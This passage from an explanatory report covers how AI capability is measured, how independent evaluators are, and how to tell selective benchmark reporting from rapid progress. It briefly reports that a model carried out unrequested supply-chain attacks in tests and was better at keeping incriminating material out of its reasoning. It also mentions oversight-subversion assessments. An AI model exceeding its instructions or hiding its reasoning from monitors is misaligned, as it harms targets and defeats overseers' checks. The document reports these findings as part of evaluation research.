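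This difference matters because developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Most benchmarks also consist of such tasks, so progress on benchmarks is likely to be faster than on work whose quality is hard to judge.

METR has also tried to measure how much more a newer model helps people than an older one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic released the two models only four months apart. But the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, and METR describes notes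 like this one as unpolished.

### Hacking skills

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on hacking tasks, and its recent results are ahead of the trend since 2024. The institute also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. TNW reported that Astra carried out an unrequested attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been more willing to go beyond its instructions, so the increase isn't purely a measure of skill.

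Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. As Bogaart and colleagues explain, the model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. The Firefox result is still strong evidence of real ability, because the model had to break into software that more than 200 million people use.

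### The evidence from real work

Better benchmark scores don't always lead to similar gains in finished work. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Programmers may have been writing code that nobody needed, or the delays may have moved to other stages, such as review and testing. In either case, the amount of code grew more than the amount of useful software people got.

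In Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on office tasks taken from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used newer OpenAI data, which showed growth between June and October in the length of internal tasks that the company's models could complete 80% of the time. This growth was much slower than extrapolations from METR's chart or the ECI would predict.

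Those extrapolations can be large. Ho and colleagues estimated a model's time horizon in minutes as exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability. Their formula gives about three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's measurement. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 corresponds to a C of about 3.66, giving a horizon of more than 120 hours, or three working weeks. Epoch's finding that Fable 5.2 falls short of an employee's standard is a good reason not to take that number literally.

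Naam's criticism applies most strongly to people who use benchmark trends to forecast what AI can do in an ordinary workplace. It applies less to the view that rapid progress explains changes in developers' reporting, because models can saturate a benchmark and still do mediocre work in an ordinary job.

Whether progress sped up again in 2026 is also disputed. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its own pace of development. METR then investigated the company with access to internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought that AI contributions to AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

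This second acceleration is clear only when the data includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration may well be real, but outsiders have to rely on METR's reading of information that Anthropic controls.

### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others. A developer may pay for the evaluator's work, decide when it gets access to a model, or restrict what it can publish.

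Epoch has taken money from companies whose models it ranks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI and commissioned an Epoch report on AI's future up to 2030. There is no sign that these payments changed Epoch's rankings, and in November Epoch ranked an Anthropic model first. But funding can influence which questions an organisation studies, and readers can't detect that influence by checking the scores.

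Developers also control early access. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores were ready on launch day because ARC Prize could test the model beforehand. An evaluator without such access must wait until the model is on sale, so its results arrive after most of the publicity. Evaluators therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if neither pays the other.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer setting the terms. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with what METR called unprecedented access. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to state its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important.

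Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's summary, translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. Outsiders learned more than they would have without this arrangement, but they can't check the most important finding.

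*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes minimum conditions that a group of evaluators has suggested for reducing these conflicts. They cover access to models, payments that depend on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. In the paper's simulated market, keeping test questions and scoring priorities private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. These results are only hypotheses for researchers to test on real companies, but they suggest that secret questions don't guarantee a useful test.

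These conflicts weaken the evidence for an acceleration in 2026 much more than the evidence for rapid progress since 2024. The longer trend appears in several organisations' tests and in competing companies' models, most of which anyone could pay to use. At that pace, we should expect developers to replace benchmarks every year or two. But a developer hiding a bad result could drop a test at the same time and give the same reason, so rapid progress doesn't show that any particular omission was innocent.

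## Which observations would tell strategic vagueness from rapid progress?

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Rapid progress alone would lead developers to drop many tests, so an outsider who suspects strategic vagueness has to look for behaviour that progress would rarely produce.

### Weighing an observation

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the observation if the developer is being vague, divided by its probability if models have outgrown the test. Multiplying the odds of vagueness before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. The probabilities in the following examples are illustrations, not estimates.

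Suppose a developer stops reporting a benchmark on which its new model would score 95%. A developer with something to hide might do this 90% of the time, but so might one with nothing to hide, because the test is saturated. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the omission doesn't help an outsider tell whether the developer is hiding something.

Now suppose the model would score 60% and rivals still report the test. A vague developer might drop the test 50% of the time and an honest one only 10%, so the vague developer is five times as likely to drop it. If the outsider had put the odds of vagueness at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), the omission raises them to 5 to 4 (56%). This is a good reason to look more closely, but it is far from proof.

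Keeping the test has to count in the developer's favour. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which would lower the probability of vagueness from 20% to 12%. A critic who notices only the tests that disappear will grow more suspicious over time, however many tests the developer keeps.

Critics can also find a suspicious gap by searching for long enough. Suppose there are ten benchmarks on which the model would score about 60%, and an honest developer has a 10% chance of dropping each one, independently of the others. The honest developer then has a 65% chance of dropping at least one, compared with almost 100% for a vague developer, so finding one missing test among the ten has a ratio of only about 1.5. The ratio of 5 applies if the critic named that benchmark before the release.

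Allowing for other causes can lower the probability of vagueness. Suppose that vagueness, rapid progress and a change of customers seemed equally likely at first, and that a developer with new customers would also drop the 60% test half of the time. The probability of vagueness is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5), or 45%, although vagueness is still five times as likely as rapid progress.

### What each explanation predicts

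| Observation | Strategic vagueness predicts | Rapid progress predicts | Where to find the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when a benchmark disappears | Any score, especially one behind rivals | Close to the highest achievable score | Archived release posts and outsiders' tests of the new model |
| Overlap between old and new tests | No release reports both | One release reports both, if time allows | Consecutive release posts |
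| Rivals' choices | Rivals keep reporting the test | Rivals drop it within months | Rivals' posts and system cards |
| Outsiders' later results | Clearly worse than the published scores | Similar once the settings match | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis or a buyer's own tests |
| Unflattering results | Rare, or only in footnotes | Alongside the good ones | A count of the rows that a rival wins |
| Date of the documents | Late when the contents are awkward | Late when releases come close together | Web archives and the date customers first got access |
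| Snapshots and harnesses | Missing where they would spoil a comparison | Missing haphazardly | Footnotes, system cards and outsiders' own runs |
| Strong and weak releases | Fuller reporting for strong ones | The same rule for both | Many releases, ranked on an independent index |

A benchmark's highest achievable score may be well below 100%. Faulty tasks limit the fair maximum on SWE-Bench Pro to around 75%, so a developer that stopped reporting it after scoring 70% would have had little improvement left to measure. An outsider needs an audit of the benchmark before treating a decision to drop it at a middling score as suspicious.

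A developer that changes tests can still let readers compare models by running the new model on the old test or the old model on the new one. OpenAI did the second when it reported GPT-5.2's score on SWE-Bench Pro next to GPT-5.4's. However, a developer can choose the new test after seeing how both models do on it. Running the new model on the old test is a better check, because readers already know earlier models' scores on it. Expense is a reasonable excuse for skipping this when an agentic test costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a poor one when the test is a list of questions.

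Rivals' choices are less informative when developers influence each other. OpenAI publicly asked other companies to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, so if they had all stopped, it would have been weak evidence that they had each independently outgrown the test. Several companies may also drop a test to hide similarly poor results. Conversely, a rival may keep an old test because its customers still ask about it.

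A developer's published score is often a few points higher than an outside evaluator's, even when both report honestly, so the gap is better compared with other developers' gaps on the same test than with zero. If most developers report scores five points above Artificial Analysis's, a 15-point gap needs an explanation but a five-point gap does not.

Some unflattering results do a developer little harm. Being beaten on one row in a table of 40 hardly matters, and according to disclosure theory, readers might have assumed worse if the developer had left it blank. An admission is stronger evidence of candour if it could delay a release or alarm a regulator. One example is OpenAI's statement that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning.

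Publishing a report on time is weaker evidence of good intentions than it used to be, because California has required a transparency report by the time of release since January 2026. Developers that are strategically vague and developers that are progressing rapidly should both usually be on time. The dates of the tests would be more useful than the date of the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the STREAM checklist, which includes an item on how long developers allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. An outsider could use this information to distinguish a company that was still working on its tests from one that had finished them and waited to publish.

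Missing test settings are weak evidence of strategic vagueness on their own, because the Evaluation Cards study found that independent testers leave out most of them too. Whether the undisclosed differences in settings favour the new model is more revealing. If developers leave out details haphazardly, the differences should favour it about half the time. If at least nine out of ten favoured it, chance would be a poor explanation, since that would happen only about 1% of the time. An outsider would have to repeat many tests under matched conditions to collect this data. A one-sided pattern could also arise without any wish to mislead, because developers tune their harnesses for their newest models.

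Comparing strong and weak releases is potentially the best of these tests, because both sets come from the same developer, but it also needs the most data. Suppose a developer publishes full results for 80% of its strong releases and 50% of its weak ones. An outsider would need about 40 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI released seven main GPT-5 models in 11 months, so a researcher would have to combine data from several companies or wait for years. Companies also give their flagships more staff and attention, which could by itself explain fuller reporting for the strongest models.

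### Three cases

The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified looks mostly like rapid progress. The best score was about 81% and the fair maximum about 84%, so there was little room left for improvement. OpenAI also published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had seen some of the answers. If a vague developer would publish such evidence 10% of the time and an honest one 50% of the time, the odds of vagueness fall to a fifth of what they were. Two observations are slight evidence of vagueness. Anthropic kept reporting the benchmark for later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI replaced it with SWE-Bench Pro in its GPT-5.4 tables instead of reporting both. But OpenAI had just explained why further scores on the old test would mean little, and outsiders confirmed that many of the test's tasks were faulty. OpenAI's poor choice of replacement was a separate mistake, probably a careless one.

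The evidence from the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card is mixed. Google published its full report 94 days after the first release and replaced the model twice in that time, which is what we'd expect if it were releasing models faster than it could document them. The model was also strong, so Google had no poor performance to hide. But the report omitted the human expert scores that would have shown how capable the model was in biology, which fits strategic vagueness somewhat better. This is weak evidence, because other researchers had already published expert scores that anyone could use for the comparison. Rapid progress can explain why Google struggled to finish the report in time, but not why it released the model to customers first. Records of when Google finished its safety tests would help more to settle the question than further study of the report.

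The evidence from Astra's launch is mixed. OpenAI published the system card with the model, recorded later corrections to it and reported that a rival was well ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. It also had good reasons to replace saturated tests. But it didn't say that Astra's and Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses, even though it knew how much the harness could affect scores.

These observations concern separate decisions, which people in different teams may have made, so combining them into one number would obscure the answer. For example, if the unlabelled harness has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the bad result on Humanity's Last Exam has a ratio of 0.5, their product is 1.5, which makes the evidence look almost balanced. Rapid progress better explains the new tests, and strategic vagueness is a plausible explanation for the label on the ARC-AGI-3 row. Confusion explains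 the scores that changed on launch day better than either.

The Astra post also shows that the direction of a few differences in test conditions can prove little. OpenAI's custom ARC-AGI-3 harness, its extra message on FrontierCode and the cap on Sol's turns in ExploitBench all favoured Astra. If each difference were equally likely to help or hurt the new model, all three would favour it by chance one time in eight. OpenAI also disclosed two of the three in footnotes.

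### Reporting old tests and naming new ones in advance

Developers could make a dropped benchmark much easier to interpret by publishing a joint final report on it, with results for their current and previous models under the same agreed conditions. Readers could then see whether a company's models were scoring 95% or 60% when it dropped the test. The results would also help researchers such as Epoch AI put old and new benchmarks on a common scale, since their method relies on models with scores on both.

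Agreeing on the test conditions would be the difficult part. Even a single company's results can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified with reasoning off for Claude 4 and on for Opus 4.6. A joint report would also have to leave out tasks that auditors had found faulty, or it would make a discredited score look reliable again. A set of questions would cost little to run, but a long agentic test would cost considerably more. A company that benefits from flattering comparisons has little reason to join unless customers ask for the results.

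Car manufacturers resisted Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, when it began in 1997. They complained that no car could achieve its top rating, but a Volvo did so five months later. Manufacturers now take part because a good rating sells cars. AI developers might respond to the same incentive, although an AI benchmark, unlike a crash test, becomes useless once every model passes it.

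Naming a few indicative tests before a release would solve the problem of critics searching for suspicious gaps afterwards. An outside group could choose the tests and ask each developer to report the results, whatever they are. A missing score would then be much more informative, because the critic couldn't have picked that test after seeing the table. It would be better for outsiders to choose the tests, because a developer could privately run 50 and, before the release, name only the five that went well.

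Developers may also be tempted to train for the tests on a public list. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a way to commit to tests without revealing them. Before anyone uses the questions, the question writers publish a hash, a short code calculated from the question file. They later release some of the questions, and others can recalculate the code to check that nobody changed them. A developer could use the same method to commit to its test settings before it sees the scores.

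Tests named months ahead may saturate or turn out to be faulty before the model is ready. A workable rule would let the developer add a replacement if it still reported the original result and explained the problem. This would take little effort and would stop a developer from calling a test obsolete only after getting a bad score.

### Audit cards

A score is easier to judge if readers know who ran the test and under what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting this, either as a separate document or as part of a system card. The form covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Auditors would also state their assumptions, justify their methods and acknowledge limitations.

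Staufer and colleagues applied the form to 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, scoring each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Reports were fairly informative about the scope of the tests, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on the selection and payment of auditors. The seven reports from the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored 0 on that last item, and the only three reports that scored above 0 came from developers.

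These scores measure how much a report explains, not whether the work was good. An auditor could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had checked the report and justifying this. The scores are still useful for checking whether a company follows the same rule each time. Google DeepMind's four reports scored between 0.56 and 1.44, but the lowest-scoring one was a card and the other three were papers, which we'd expect to contain more.

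The form would take little time to fill in, since the auditors already know most of the answers. The main objection is that some answers are confidential. Staufer and colleagues suggest redactions, which at least show readers that something is missing. A standard form can also lead every auditor to write the same cautious sentences. The form would also lengthen system cards, which already average around 30,000 words, so a one-page summary might be more useful to most readers.

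### Partly private tests

Private questions can help to separate real progress from contamination. Suppose an organisation writes 400 questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest sealed. A model that has really improved should do about equally well on both halves, but one that has memorised the public questions should do worse on the sealed ones. With scores around 80%, the gap would have to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

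Complete secrecy would make such a test hard to trust. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend that organisations keep the questions, answers and scoring rules private but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this with the SAT, the American university admission test, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

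Publishing a benchmark's design would help readers spot biases unrelated to leaked questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* objects that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five selected models had failed. This puts those models at a disadvantage against newcomers. In an extreme case, two models might each solve half of all possible tasks but score 100% and 0% on a test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails.

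Test questions are harder to keep secret from AI models than from students. Truong and colleagues point out that an evaluator testing a model over the internet sends every question to the model's developer, which could store the questions and train on them. A sealed test environment would prevent this, but the developer would have to run its model on someone else's machines or let an outsider control its own. Few companies would risk having their model stolen for the sake of a benchmark.

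The alternative is to replace questions continually and publish the old ones so that others can check them. This requires a steady supply of experts to write questions, and each new set has to be about as hard as the last. Whoever controls the secret questions also has a lot of power. Truong and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when a company both runs a private benchmark and sells services to the developers it ranks.

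### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could answer many of these questions if they could see what a developer knew when it published. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since signed agreements, but the terms differ widely.

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require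 narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Important limit |
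|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Strict conditions on using what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
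| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements don't yet amount to the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it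 hasn't already approved.

The conditions on interviews matter because employees could explain why the company left out a result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but they know how it handled earlier outside reviews.

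Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If the assessors use these rights, readers will at least know where the assessments are incomplete.

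Time can limit an investigation as much as access does. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than their own. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.) Apollo's team of six will have four months, which should allow much more careful work.

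Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A non-profit that raises its own money avoids this conflict, but it still depends on the developer for access.

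Outside reviewers have published unwelcome findings despite these pressures. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic gave METR much wider access five months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

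Even with full access, evaluators can't remove all uncertainty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. An evaluator might establish that a company honestly reported everything it found, even though the tests missed something important.

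The agreements also focus on safety, and none of the assignments specifically covers the benchmark tables in release posts. Transluce's comes closest, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 on how OpenAI uses its alignment tests in release decisions. A developer could ask an embedded evaluator to publish how many benchmarks the developer ran before a launch, how many it reported, and how many of the unreported scores were worse than a rival's. These figures would not reveal trade secrets or dangerous methods, and they would fill the most important gap in the evidence about selective reporting.
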